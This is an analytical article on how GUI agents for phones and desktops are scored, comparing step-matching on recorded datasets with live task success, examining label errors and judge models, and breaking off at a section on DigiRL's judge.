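Zhang, Wu and colleagues scored two agents on the 506 test episodes of Android in the Zoo. They retrained Auto-UI, the agent from *You Only Look at Screens*, on their own data, and used CogAgent, a much larger vision-language model, without further training. They measured action type, full match and goal progress, which is how far through the episode the first error occurs. In the Bluetooth example, the first error comes after two of the five steps, so goal progress would be 40%.

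| Score (%) | Auto-UI | CogAgent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Action type only | 73.8 | 65.9 |
| Full match | 34.5 | 44.5 |
| Goal progress | 6.6 | 13.8 |

When the same behaviour is scored on all three measures, Auto-UI does better than CogAgent on action type and worse on the other two. Much of the difference comes from taps. On steps where the person tapped, Auto-UI's action fully matched 12.7% of the time, compared with 51.5% for CogAgent.

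Scoring only the type of action can also miss a large difference between agents. In Jin and colleagues' comparison on the same dataset, GPT-4o chose the right type of action 70.0% of the time, and an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, did so 71.4% of the time. When the details had to match too, GPT-4o scored 35.3% and the Qwen agent 57.5%.

The choice of measure still affects how recent models rank. In Yu and colleagues' tests on AndroidControl, Gemini 3.6 Flash beat GPT-5.6 on action type, 76.0% to 71.9%, but GPT-5.6 led on full match, 59.8% to 57.3%. On Android in the Zoo, GPT-5.6 fully matched the recorded action on only 41.3% of steps. A small agent from 2023 scored 73.1%, but under a more lenient rule and after training on hundreds of thousands of recordings from the same raters, so the two scores provide almost no evidence about which agent is better at using a phone.

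Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025), in *AndroidControl-Curated*, tried to isolate the effect of the tap rule. They scored five agents on the harder AndroidControl tasks, first by distance from the recorded point and then by whether the tap fell inside the target's box. The scores rose by between 6.9 and 11.5 points, on identical data. The order of two agents also changed. InfiGUI-R1 led the researchers' own Magma-R1 by 59.0% to 57.6% under the point rule, and trailed it by 67.6% to 69.1% under the box rule. (They define success as getting every step of a task right, but scores this high are plausible only as step accuracy.)

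The change to the tap rule can't explain the whole increase. Changing how taps are matched should not affect action-type accuracy, yet Qwen3-VL-235B's rose from 67.3% to 82.9%, so something else must have differed between the two runs. InfiGUI-R1 gives a cleaner comparison because its type accuracy changed by only 0.7 points while its overall score rose by 8.6. The new rule is largely a return to the element boxes that Li, Bishop and colleagues specified when they released AndroidControl, although Leung and colleagues present point matching as the dataset's original method.

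## How well step scores predict finished tasks

A fairer matching rule makes step accuracy a better measure of single actions, but a user wants the whole task done. An agent that matches 90% of recorded actions will fully match only about 43% of eight-step episodes if its errors fall at random. It needs about 92% step accuracy to fully match half of these episodes and nearly 99% to match nine in ten.

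### How errors add up

If each step matches with probability *p*, independently of the others, an episode of *n* steps matches completely with probability

*p*<sup>*n*</sup>

In *VEM*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a phone agent with the help of a second model that rates possible actions, then scored it and six other agents on recordings from Android-in-the-Wild. The test had 100 General episodes, averaging 7.8 steps, and 91 Web Shopping episodes, averaging 8.5. The table uses their results to check the formula, comparing the share of episodes each agent matched completely with the share predicted from its step accuracy.

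| Agent (all figures %) | General: step accuracy | Predicted | Actual | Web Shopping: step accuracy | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0 | 9 | 30.6 | 0 | 0 |
| CogAgent | 73.7 | 9 | 16 | 72.2 | 6 | 9 |
| DigiRL, recordings only | 80.0 | 18 | 21 | 80.2 | 15 | 14 |
| VEM | 82.6 | 23 | 28 | 81.1 | 17 | 21 |
| DigiRL, with live training | 83.3 | 24 | 23 | 78.5 | 13 | 17 |
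| Auto-UI | 83.3 | 24 | 20 | 78.0 | 12 | 18 |
| SeeClick | 83.3 | 24 | 26 | 79.1 | 14 | 18 |

The formula predicts that the three agents with 83.3% step accuracy on General will match 24% of episodes, and they matched 20%, 23% and 26%. In a test of 100 episodes, a score near 24% has a standard error of about four points, so chance alone could explain those differences. On Web Shopping, most of the agents scored higher than the formula predicts, usually by three to six points.

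Part of the reason is that errors cluster in some episodes, which leaves more of the others free of errors. Suppose an agent gets 95% of steps right in half of its episodes and 65% in the other half. Its average is 80%, so the formula predicts that it will match 17% of eight-step episodes. It actually matches 66% of the easy ones and 3% of the hard ones, or 35% overall.

Differences in length have a similar effect. At 80% per step, a three-step episode matches 51% of the time and a thirteen-step one 5% of the time. An equal mix of the two averages 28%, compared with 17% if every episode has eight steps. GPT-4o is the clearest case in the table. The formula predicts that it would match about one General episode in 7,000, but it matched nine in a hundred. Those episodes were presumably short or unusually easy.

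These step scores are surprisingly high. SeeClick scores about 80% here but averaged 59.3% over all five subsets in Cheng and colleagues' own test, even though Zheng and colleagues used the data split that Cheng and colleagues proposed. The training or the scoring rule may have differed, so the figures are more useful for comparing step accuracy with complete match than for judging how good the agents are.

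Because errors compound, an extra point of step accuracy also raises complete match more when an agent is already strong. Over 7.8 steps, going from 83% to 84% step accuracy raises complete match by about two points, while going from 95% to 96% raises it by nearly six. A recorded test of a few hundred steps can't reliably detect a one-point difference in step accuracy.

### Why live success can differ

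Complete match still compares an agent's actions with a recording. When Zheng and colleagues ran the same agents live, the three with identical step accuracy on General finished between 25% and 39% of the tasks.

Step scores are an imperfect predictor of finished tasks partly because more than one action can be right at a given step. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran their agent on the same tasks many times in *OPENCUA*, which describes open models and data for agents that operate desktop computers. Asked to reopen the last closed browser tab, the agent sometimes used a keyboard shortcut and sometimes went through the history menu. A match with a recording is therefore fairly good evidence that an action was right, but a mismatch is weaker evidence that it was wrong.

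A live agent also reaches screens that are not in the recordings. A wrong tap may open a login page or an advertisement. If the agent handles such screens badly, its step accuracy will overstate how often it finishes tasks.

Step accuracy counts all wrong steps equally, although a live agent can recover from some of them. An agent that taps the wrong menu may only need to press the back button. But Wang and colleagues found that forgetting to click "Save" could make an otherwise correct run fail.

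These effects differ between agents, which makes them a bigger problem for comparisons. In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to operate phones and websites. Three versions of one model, trained on the same recordings with different methods, matched 45.7%, 45.5% and 44.5% of steps on AndroidControl's high-level instructions. On AndroidWorld, they finished 5.2%, 11.3% and 13.0% of the tasks, in the same order. The numbers of finished tasks are small (6, 13 and 15 out of 115), but the step scores did not predict the difference.

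When Yang and colleagues trained and ran their agent without written reasoning, step accuracy on a recorded web test rose slightly, from 42.7% to 43.4%, and step accuracy on AndroidControl fell from 55.8% to 48.7%. Task success on AndroidWorld fell by about half, from 25.2% to 12.2%. Reasoning may help most when the agent has to notice that something has gone wrong, which it seldom has to do on a recorded route.

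### A minimum for live success

Yang and colleagues also derived a lower bound on live success from step accuracy:

*J* ≥ 1 − *H* × *C* × (1 − *M* − *V*)

*J* is the chance that the agent finishes the task live, and *H* is the largest number of steps. *M* is the chance that, on a recorded screen, the agent picks the recorded action, and *V* is the chance that it picks another action that would also have worked. *C* measures how much the agent's live screens differ from the recorded ones. Its lowest possible value is 1, when the two sets of screens have the same frequencies. If some screen is three times as common at some point in live runs as in the recordings, *C* is at least 3.

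The proof assumes that a task fails only if the agent takes at least one invalid action. On recorded screens, the chance of an invalid action is 1 − *M* − *V*, and on live screens it is at most *C* times that. The chance of at least one invalid action in *H* steps can't exceed the sum of the chances at each step, which gives the formula. Unlike *p*<sup>*n*</sup>, the bound doesn't require errors to be independent. It covers the worst case, in which each error makes a different episode fail.

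The assumptions are demanding. The agent must fail only by taking an invalid action, but it can also fail by taking a valid but slow route and running out of steps, or because the site interrupts it with a CAPTCHA. The recorded action must always be valid, which isn't true of the datasets in use. Every situation the agent meets in live use must also occur in the recordings. Yang and colleagues count the agent's history as part of the situation, so reaching a familiar screen by a new route can break this condition.

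In the General figures from *VEM*, *M* is 0.833 and *H* is 7.8. If *C* is 1 and *V* is zero, the bound says only that live success is at least −30%, which guarantees nothing. If the agent picks a valid unrecorded action 10% of the time, the minimum rises to 48%, but it drops below zero again if *C* is 2. An ordinary recorded test measures neither *V* nor *C*.

A higher step score raises the minimum success rate, other things being equal, but live success can still fall. Yang and colleagues give an example in which a single screen offers the recorded action, another valid action and a wrong one. One agent picks the recorded action 20% of the time, the other valid action 70% and the wrong one 10%, so its step accuracy is 20% and its success rate is 90%. A second agent picks them 40%, 10% and 50% of the time, so its step accuracy is 40% but its success rate is only 50%. Training an agent to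 imitate one person's choices could, in principle, turn the first agent into the second.

The bound is most useful for judging when to trust a change in step accuracy. If *M* improves while *V* and *C* stay roughly constant, the agent has probably become better at the task.

### Measured links between recorded and live scores

*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares six models' average step accuracy on five recorded datasets with their success rates on AndroidWorld. It scores the recordings both in the ordinary way and with a variant it calls semi-online.

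The semi-live variant uses the same recorded screens and changes only the history the agent receives. In an ordinary recorded test, that history contains the steps of the person who made the recording, so the agent has to continue a plan it didn't make. In the semi-live variant, the harness adds the agent's own action and reasoning to the history if the action matches the recording, and the person's action if it doesn't.

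| Model | Step accuracy, ordinary (%) | Step accuracy, semi-live (%) | AndroidWorld success (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 56.7 | 55.9 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 60.4 | 62.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 57.7 | 52.0 |
| UI-Venus-72B | 74.1 | 76.2 | 65.9 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 65.5 | 67.4 | 66.4 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 71.0 | 71.7 | 67.0 |

Ordinary step accuracy gave an R² of 0.48, so a straight line through the six points accounts for 48% of the variation in live success. The semi-live variant gave 0.62, which Qu and colleagues take as evidence that it reflects live performance better.

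Six points are too few to establish that the variant predicts better than ordinary matching. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.27 to 0.96 for ordinary matching and from −0.06 to 0.98 for the variant. Both ranges include zero, so there may be no correlation in either case. The comparison also depends heavily on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which scores far below the others in live tests. Without it, R² is 0.67 for ordinary matching and 0.65 for the variant, so the variant no longer has an advantage.

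Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking has the lowest ordinary step accuracy of the six models, about two points below Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but it finished four times as many live tasks. It also did better on live tasks than Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a larger model that doesn't write out its reasoning first, even though the larger model's step accuracy is nearly six points higher. As in Yang and colleagues' experiment, the recorded test seems to underestimate the benefit of reasoning. UI-Venus-72B leads GUI-Owl-7B by almost nine points on the recordings, but the two are level on live tasks.

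Yang and colleagues tested a larger sample of 13 single-model agents on both AndroidControl and AndroidWorld, and the two sets of scores give an R² of about 0.75. Four of those agents are trained versions of four others, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. Still, the correlation is fairly strong, perhaps because one team ran all the tests and both benchmarks use English-language Android apps. By contrast, two of the five datasets in Qu and colleagues' average consist of Chinese apps.

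The exceptions involve training. GPT-4o, with a separate model to locate buttons, matched 57.0% of AndroidControl steps and finished 42.6% of AndroidWorld tasks. Yang and colleagues' three-billion-parameter agent matched 57.3% and finished 25.2%. That agent had learned from recordings that included AndroidControl's training data, so it may have picked up how the people in that dataset used their phones, which helps more with matching their steps than with finishing tasks.

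Yang and colleagues also saved versions of two models at intervals during training, while rewarding them for matching recorded actions, and compared the versions' AndroidControl and AndroidWorld scores. The correlation was 0.76 overall, 0.89 in runs with a penalty for drifting from the starting model (a KL penalty), and 0.63 in runs without it. This difference is what the bound would suggest, since the penalty limits how much *V* and *C* can change.

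The reported significance levels imply about 14 saved versions in each group. Successive versions of one model are closely related, so these roughly 28 versions provide weaker evidence than 28 separate agents would. The evidence supports using step scores to track one agent through training, which is easier than ranking agents from different laboratories.

Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the problem of alternative routes by listing several acceptable actions for each step in AgentNetBench, a set of 100 recorded tasks on Windows and macOS. They report that its ranking generally agrees with that of OSWorld-Verified, a live test of desktop tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 67.0% on the recordings and 5.0% live, OpenAI's computer-use agent scored 73.1% and 31.4%, and Wang and colleagues' own OpenCUA-32B scored 79.1% and 34.8%. Live success rose with the recorded score, but far from proportionally.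 OpenAI's agent scored about six points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-72B on the recordings and succeeded about six times as often live, while OpenCUA-32B scored another six points higher on the recordings but only 3.4 points higher live.

The smaller OpenCUA-7B is an exception. It scored 75.2% on the recordings, ahead of OpenAI's agent, but finished only 26.6% of live tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute the high recorded scores of their own models to training on similar tasks with the same set of actions. Another cause may be that OpenCUA-7B correctly declared the end of a task only 44.3% of the time, compared with 80.0% for OpenAI's agent. That decision comes up once per episode, so it hardly affects an average over all steps, but an agent that can't tell when it has finished may stop early or undo its work.

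AgentNetBench's results don't show how much the longer lists of acceptable actions helped, because they don't include the same agents' scores with one accepted action per step.

### Errors in AndroidControl's labels

Sometimes the recorded action is wrong. After changing the tap rule, Leung and colleagues looked for such errors in the harder AndroidControl tasks. They selected the samples that three agents (Qwen3-VL-235B, InfiGUI-R1 and GUI-R1) had all failed. They gave each sample and the failed attempts to a language model, which named a cause and proposed a correction. Human experts checked a large random subset of the proposals.

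| Type of error | Share of samples | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Wrong recorded action | 37.63% | Swiping left in an art app when the wanted search results are already on the screen |
| Unclear instruction | 24.13% | Getting inspiration from a named artist's work, with no indication of where to find it |
| Several valid actions | 8.12% | Typing a recipe search, when tapping the search bar first is equally valid |

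It isn't clear which samples the table's shares are based on. Leung and colleagues write that the three types together affect over 70% of AndroidControl samples, but elsewhere they say that about 30% of the benchmark is flawed. The two figures would be easier to reconcile if the table's shares referred only to the samples that all three agents failed.

The 8.12% figure is a poor estimate of how often a step has more than one valid action. A sample passed without review if any of the three agents chose the recorded action, even if other actions would also have worked. Leung and colleagues also assign each sample a single cause, though a sample with an unclear instruction may have several valid actions too.

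Correcting the data raised the five agents' scores by 3.1 to 6.2 points, a smaller increase than the change to the tap rule produced. Qwen3-VL-235B, for example, went from 71.7% to 76.5%. Some of the increase may come from easier tasks rather than fairer scoring. The corrected instruction for the art example is to explore the app's "Daily Deviations" section, so the agent no longer has to work out where to look.

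The method could also favour some models. Leung and colleagues reviewed only samples that all three of their chosen agents had failed, so a correction could raise those agents' scores but not lower them. Any other agent could lose a point if it had matched the original label. If one of the three had matched a wrong label, the label stayed and the agent kept its point.

In practice, Magma-R1 gained the most, though it wasn't one of the three. Leung and colleagues developed it themselves and trained it on 2,400 samples selected from the corrected data, so it may have learned the conventions of the corrections. InfiGUI-R1, trained on 31,000 original samples, gained the least. The order of the five agents didn't change at this stage, but Magma-R1's lead over InfiGUI-R1 grew from 1.5 points to 4.6. Reviewing a random sample, without regard to which agents had failed, would have avoided most of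 these problems.

Yang and colleagues started with 500 AndroidControl steps that earlier researchers had sampled and asked Qwen3-VL-32B whether each recorded action matched the step's written description. They kept 398 steps and estimated the error rate at about 20%. The filter could introduce bias because it removes steps where a Qwen model disagrees with the label, and their agents are also built on Qwen models. It also doesn't check whether other actions would have been valid.

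If 20% of labels were wrong and the errors fell at random, a perfect agent would match every step in only about 29% of AndroidControl's episodes, which average 5.5 steps. The real error rate is probably lower. When Qu and colleagues gave UI-TARS-72B the step-by-step descriptions, it matched 95.1% of the original actions, which would be hard to do if a fifth of those actions contradicted the descriptions. They left out steps that open an app, which may explain part of the difference.

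### What recorded tests are still good for

Recorded tests work best for skills that take one step and have one right answer, such as finding a described button. When *H* is 1 and no other action is valid, Yang and colleagues' bound loses most of its slack. When they trained models only to locate elements, without the drift penalty, scores on two tests of that skill had a correlation of about 0.98. Both tests used stored screenshots, so this is evidence that the scores are consistent across tests, not that they predict live success.

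Finishing a task also takes more than locating buttons. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-32B located them slightly better than their smaller model, OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B, on one test (46.5% to 45.7%) and much better on another. But Qwen2.5-VL-32B finished only 3.9% of live desktop tasks, while OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B finished 23.0%.

Testing an agent during training on recorded steps it has not practised can reveal overfitting early. In Yang and colleagues' runs without the penalty, the training reward kept rising while scores fell on both AndroidWorld and the recorded test, AndroidControl, which does not require running a phone. Breaking down a recorded test's score by type of action can also point to a specific weakness, such as OpenCUA-7B's trouble recognizing the end of a task.

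Testing agents on recorded steps takes few resources, which allows some experiments that would be impractical live. To measure how consistently agents choose the same action, Qu and colleagues sampled 512 responses to each of 3,438 recorded steps, about 1.8 million responses for each model and setting. They found that written reasoning made agents' choices more varied, which helped on steps the agent usually got wrong but hurt on steps it usually got right. Reasoning lowered the score when agents had one attempt per step, but raised it when any of eight attempts could count. This may partly explain why reasoning does better live, where an agent often gets a second chance at the same screen.

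Recordings can also cover many more apps. Qu and colleagues' HyperTrack dataset has tasks from 674 Chinese apps, while AndroidWorld covers 20 apps.

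## General and Web Shopping as live tests, and which is harder

Android-in-the-Wild supplies instructions and recordings, but no software for running the tasks on a phone and marking the results. The 2024 paper DigiRL, which presents an agent that learns by practising on emulators, turned the General and Web Shopping subsets into live tests. Other teams have kept using them, so a live success rate on Android-in-the-Wild often refers to these tasks, 96 from each subset.

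### Turning recordings into live tasks

*Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (2024) had already used the dataset for live testing, with 40 tasks each from General, Web Shopping and Google Apps. It left out Install because the tasks require credit card details and weren't safe to run. *DigiRL* leaves out both Install and Google Apps because their tasks need an active Google account, and using accounts on many emulators at once can trigger security checks. It also leaves out Single, which its researchers considered too short to test multi-step control, although the recorded episodes average about three screens. The remaining subsets, General and Web Shopping, have 5% of the recordings but 46% of the instructions.

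The live version of General uses the original instructions, such as "How much does a 2 bedroom apartment rent for in Denver?" The agent starts on the phone's home screen and may take up to 10 actions. The recorded demonstrations average nine screens, but the raters started from random screens, which often meant extra steps. From the home screen, an agent can tap the search bar, type the question and press enter, which takes three actions and leaves several for correcting a mistake.

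Web Shopping changed much more. The researchers removed Amazon's site and the step of adding a product to the cart because both often brought up CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors. They kept five shops, including Best Buy and Walmart, and three operations, which make up three levels of difficulty. The limit is 20 actions.

| Level | What the agent has to do | Example |
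|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Open the shop's website | Go to bestbuy.com |
| 2 | Open the website and search for a product | Go to bestbuy.com and search for "logitech g933" |
| 3 | Open the website, search and select a result | Do the same search, then select the first result |

These tasks are easier than many in the recorded subset. The instructions list the operations in order, so the agent needs little planning, and no task involves emptying a cart or checking out. A good score shows that an agent can find products on shopping sites, but not that it can buy them.

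It isn't clear how many of General's test tasks were new to DigiRL. If DigiRL's 545 training tasks are the subset's 545 instructions, every test task was also a training task. *Hi-Agent* offers a partial check, because six tasks appear among the first 96 on both its training and test lists. If those lists were the same as DigiRL's, and the training list contained all 96 test tasks in random order, about 17 of them, rather than six, should be among its first 96 (96 × 96 / 545).

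Six is well below 17, which suggests that the overlap is only partial. Scaled up to the full training list, a count of six would mean about 34 of the 96 test tasks also appear there. This is a very rough estimate, because the count is small and the lists may not be in random order. The published figures don't establish the extent of the overlap, so DigiRL's General score is not good evidence of how the agent handles unfamiliar instructions.

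### DigiRL's results in 2024

DigiRL starts from Auto-UI, Zhang and Zhang's agent, which was trained to imitate the recordings. It first trains the agent on Auto-UI's own saved attempts, 608 at General tasks and 528 at Web Shopping tasks. The agent then practises on live emulators, where a judge model marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The training favours actions that lead to better results than expected and tasks the agent can still learn from.

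The table gives success rates on the test tasks. The last column is the General score minus the Web Shopping score, with a 95% margin of error calculated as if each score came from 96 randomly chosen tasks.

| Agent | General (%) | Web Shopping (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DigiRL | 71.9 | 67.2 | +4.7 ± 13.0 |
| CogAgent | 25.0 | 38.5 | −13.5 ± 13.0 |
| Auto-UI | 14.6 | 17.7 | −3.1 ± 10.4 |
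| GPT-4V, numbered elements | 13.5 | 8.3 | +5.2 ± 8.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, numbered elements | 16.7 | 11.5 | +5.2 ± 9.8 |
| GPT-4V with AppAgent | 17.7 | 8.3 | +9.4 ± 9.4 |

With numbered elements, the harness draws a number on each element it detects in the screenshot, and the model picks a number instead of giving coordinates. AppAgent is a harness that finds elements through the phone's text tree and prepares by exploring an app or using a person's demonstration. Neither method helped the general-purpose models of the time much.

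These scores are now mainly of historical interest. By October 2025, the agent in *Hi-Agent* had completed 87.9% of the General tasks, using two models with three billion parameters each. The same researchers used a pair of larger open models to produce training examples, and that pair completed 93.2% of the first 96 tasks with no further training.

### What 96 tasks can show

A score of 71.9% corresponds to 69 tasks out of 96. For a success rate *p* measured on *n* randomly chosen tasks, the standard error is

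√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.719 × 0.281 / 96) ≈ 0.046

The 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or about 9 points either way. The margin on the difference between two such scores is larger, about 13 points for DigiRL. Its 4.7-point gap between General and Web Shopping is therefore compatible with General being anywhere from 18 points easier to 8 points harder. Reducing the margin on the gap to 5 points would have required about 650 tasks from each subset, more than General has.

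The published scores have much smaller margins, 71.9 ± 1.1 and 67.2 ± 1.5, but these measure only the spread between repeated runs on the same tasks. They don't account for the chance that a different 96 tasks would have been easier or harder. Even the 9-point margin is approximate, because the test uses the first 96 tasks on each list rather than a random sample.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's results show how much the choice of tasks can matter. With numbered elements, it completed 32.3% of a sample of General's training tasks but only 16.7% of the test tasks. The DigiRL researchers hadn't trained it on either set, so their training can't explain the difference. The DigiRL agent completed more of the test tasks (71.9%) than the training tasks (63.5%).

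Results may also vary more between runs than originally reported. *Towards Efficient Online Tuning of VLM Agents via Counterfactual Soft Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 62.7 ± 5.3 on General and 64.2 ± 6.1 on Web Shopping for DigiRL retrained with three random seeds, which puts Web Shopping slightly ahead.

The trained models that accompany *DigiRL*'s code also score higher on Web Shopping than on General. The documentation lists the model from the first run at 70.8% on General and 75.0% on Web Shopping. The Web Shopping figure is hard to reconcile with the paper, which reports an average of 67.2 with a spread of 1.5, because no two or three runs with that average and spread could include a 75.0. The figure may come from a later test.

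### How the agents failed

DigiRL sorts failed attempts into three types. In some, the agent made a mistake, such as opening the wrong page, and never recovered. In others, it got stuck partway along a correct route, for example by typing a search without submitting it. In the rest, it reached the wrong result and treated the task as finished, for example after finding the right laptop at the wrong shop.

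Training reduced all three types of failure, most consistently failures to recover. This makes sense because the recordings contain few mistakes, while an agent practising on an emulator sees what happens after its own errors.

Feng and colleagues describe one such error on Walmart's site, where the agent opens a "Share" page by accident and needs to press back or home. When they sampled repeated responses from an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, it kept trying to tap the search box, which didn't respond on that screen. With their method, which encourages the agent to vary the few words in its output that determine the action, one of the sampled responses was to press home.

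*Hi-Agent* reports that its agent also sometimes failed because it stopped too early, misread the instruction or went to an unsuitable app. Some failures had more to do with the shop than with the agent. In one run, the shop didn't have the requested product, and the agent kept swiping until it reached the step limit. In another, the page loaded slowly and the agent had no "wait" action, so it used up its steps trying repeatedly to open the site.

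Failures from slow pages and other outside causes became more common after the agent was trained. Before training, it often failed before reaching the right website, so it had fewer chances to run into such problems.

### Which subset is harder

Which of General and Web Shopping is harder depends on whether one compares single steps, whole recorded tasks or live tasks. Rawles and colleagues report step accuracy by subset for their best agent, the imitation agent with history.

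| Step accuracy (%) | General | Web Shopping | Google Apps | Install | Single |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 63.7 | 68.5 | 75.7 | 77.5 | 80.3 |
| Unseen Android version | 52.5 | 56.7 | 63.4 | 66.5 | 77.0 |
| Unseen subject | 65.4 | 69.5 | 48.4 | 76.4 | 82.8 |
| Unseen verb | 64.1 | 68.4 | 57.4 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| Unseen domain | n/a | 49.6 | n/a | 66.9 | 62.6 |

General has the lowest score on the standard split. It trails Web Shopping by 4.1 to 4.8 points on all four splits that include both, and the test sets are much larger than 96 episodes, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the agent had less General data to learn from, with about a third as many recordings as for Web Shopping.

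Zheng and colleagues' recorded test reversed the order for six of their seven agents, including GPT-4o, which matched slightly more steps on General than on Web Shopping. Even in recorded tests, then, which category is harder depends on the agents and on how the researchers divided the data.

General is easier than Web Shopping by whole-episode accuracy, because its episodes are shorter. The Rawles agent's step accuracy is 63.7% on General and 68.5% on Web Shopping. If errors are independent, it would match every action in a nine-step General episode 1.7% of the time (0.637<sup>9</sup>), and in a thirteen-step Web Shopping episode 0.7% of the time (0.685<sup>13</sup>). It would need 73.2% step accuracy on Web Shopping to match whole episodes as often as on General.

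The live results from 2024 don't show whether General or Web Shopping is harder. DigiRL and the prompted models did better on General, while CogAgent and Auto-UI did better on Web Shopping. Only CogAgent's gap clearly exceeds its margin, and only by half a point. GPT-4V with AppAgent did better on General by about as much as its margin.

*MobileGUI-RL* provides much stronger evidence that shopping can be harder. It reports live scores for nine models on 300 General tasks and 150 Web Shopping tasks, and seven of the nine scored at least 18 points higher on General.

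| Success rate (%) | General | Web Shopping |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.0 | 20.0 |
| The same model after live training | 65.3 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 42.7 | 24.7 |
| The same model after live training | 58.0 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 51.3 | 31.3 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 48.0 | 16.7 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 15.7 | 17.3 |

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gap of 29 points is more than three times its 95% margin. However, these tasks aren't DigiRL's 96, and the training differs too. DigiRL practised on shopping tasks much like those in its test, whereas the models in *MobileGUI-RL* practised on 436 tasks that the researchers generated by having an agent explore apps. That training raised the General scores by 15 or 16 points and the Web Shopping scores by only 3 to 6. Either the models learned little about shopping sites from it, or something other than their skill limited the shopping scores.

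Web Shopping seems harder for an agent that hasn't practised on shopping sites, mainly because its tasks take more steps and depend on more complicated websites. Agents trained on DigiRL's simplified tasks show no reliable difference between the two sets. General's lower step accuracy in the original recorded test is weak evidence about live difficulty, because the scoring may account for much of the gap.

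### Where the difficulty comes from

Longer tasks are harder because every extra action is another chance to fail. A General question may take three actions from the home screen. A level-three shopping task takes about eight: tap the search bar, type the shop's address, press enter, open the site from the results, tap its search box, type the product, press enter and select a result. If each action succeeds 95% of the time and the agent never recovers from a mistake, it finishes 86% of the three-action tasks and 66% of the eight-action ones. Web Shopping's higher step limit gives the agent time to recover, but doesn't reduce the number of actions a task requires.

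Length can't explain General's low step accuracy. Install episodes average 9.7 screens and General episodes 9.0, yet the same agent's step accuracy was almost 14 points higher on Install. Ambiguity is a more likely cause, since an agent answering an open question can easily make a reasonable choice that differs from the rater's. The agent may also word its search differently, but that can't have lowered the scores, because the published scoring rule doesn't compare typed text.

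In a live test, the same ambiguity can help the agent, since the judge can accept any route that leads to an answer. According to *Hi-Agent*, over 70% of General's training and test tasks are searches, and an agent can handle most of them by opening Chrome and typing the question. Shopping tasks allow less freedom, because the instruction names the shop and the product. This may be why General looks harder than Web Shopping in the original recorded test but easier in many live tests.

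An agent also has to tap the right spot on the screen. *Hi-Agent* reports that DigiRL's success rate on General tasks fell from 71.9% to 27.6% when the tasks started from the list of all apps instead of the home screen. When asked for a good restaurant in Las Vegas, DigiRL opened Contacts instead of Chrome and then kept repeating wrong actions. It had apparently learned where Chrome's icon usually sits rather than what it looks like. The success rate of the paper's own agent, which first states the next step in words and then locates the target, fell only from 87.9% to 83.2%.

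Inaccurate tapping probably accounted for much of the trouble that general-purpose models had with these tasks. In the same paper, GPT-4o alone completed 17.7% of General tasks. Its score rose to 79.8%, without extra training, when one model planned each step and another carried it out. This setup also makes the model reason before each action, so the 62-point gain is only a rough measure of how much inaccurate tapping lowered the score.

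Shopping sites add obstacles that have little to do with the agent's ability, such as missing products and slow pages. Removing Amazon and the cart eliminated many CAPTCHAs but not these problems. *Hi-Agent* also found errors in the Web Shopping test environment. Its agent scored 68.8% on the original version and over 90% after the errors were corrected. For this agent, Web Shopping looked 19 points harder than General before the corrections and slightly easier after them.

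The errors may also have hidden differences between agents. On General, *Hi-Agent*'s agent beat DigiRL's published score by 16 points, but on the uncorrected Web Shopping tasks it led by only 1.6. Feng and colleagues' best agent scored 70.5% on Web Shopping, also close to DigiRL's 67.2%. If a quarter or more of the tasks were nearly impossible, good agents would all score around 70%, however much they differed in skill. This explanation is uncertain because the three teams ran their tests at different times, and the websites may have changed in between.

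## Judging success from screenshots

DigiRL's success rates on General and Web Shopping come from a model that judges screenshots, because these tasks have no built-in answer key. "What's a good restaurant in New York?" has hundreds of acceptable answers, which change as restaurants open and close. Even a definite result, such as a speaker in a Best Buy cart, is stored on the shop's servers, where testers can't read it.

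People can judge such runs, but slowly. DigiRL's agent made about 1,000 live attempts during training on each of the two subsets, and each attempt had to be judged.

### How a judge model works

The judge receives the instruction and one or more screenshots from the run, often with the list of actions and sometimes with the agent's final reply. Its prompt describes what counts as success. The judge usually writes a short explanation and then a verdict.

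In 2024, *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* tested two ways of using models to judge success from screenshots. In one, GPT-4V judged from the last screenshot whether the agent had succeeded. In the other, a smaller vision-language model described the screenshot, and a text-only model, GPT-4 or Mixtral, judged from the description. The researchers didn't give the describing model the instruction, because doing so made it more likely to describe helpful details that weren't on the screen. Adding earlier screenshots didn't improve the verdicts in their first trials, so they mostly used only the last one, together with the agent's actions.

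On 120 Android-in-the-Wild tasks, the judges' verdicts matched a person's in 90% to 93% of cases. The judges assessed runs by three agents as well as the original human recordings. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites where programs check the results, the judges agreed with the programs 74% to 82% of the time.

The WebArena figures are less impressive than they look because the agent completed only about 15% of the tasks. A judge that marked every run a failure would have matched the programs about 85% of the time, so an agreement figure means little without the agents' success rate.

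The judges ranked the four sets of Android runs in the same order as people did. Ranking by step accuracy reversed one pair. The larger version of Auto-UI matched more recorded actions than the smaller one but completed almost no tasks live.

### DigiRL's judge and its 2.8% error

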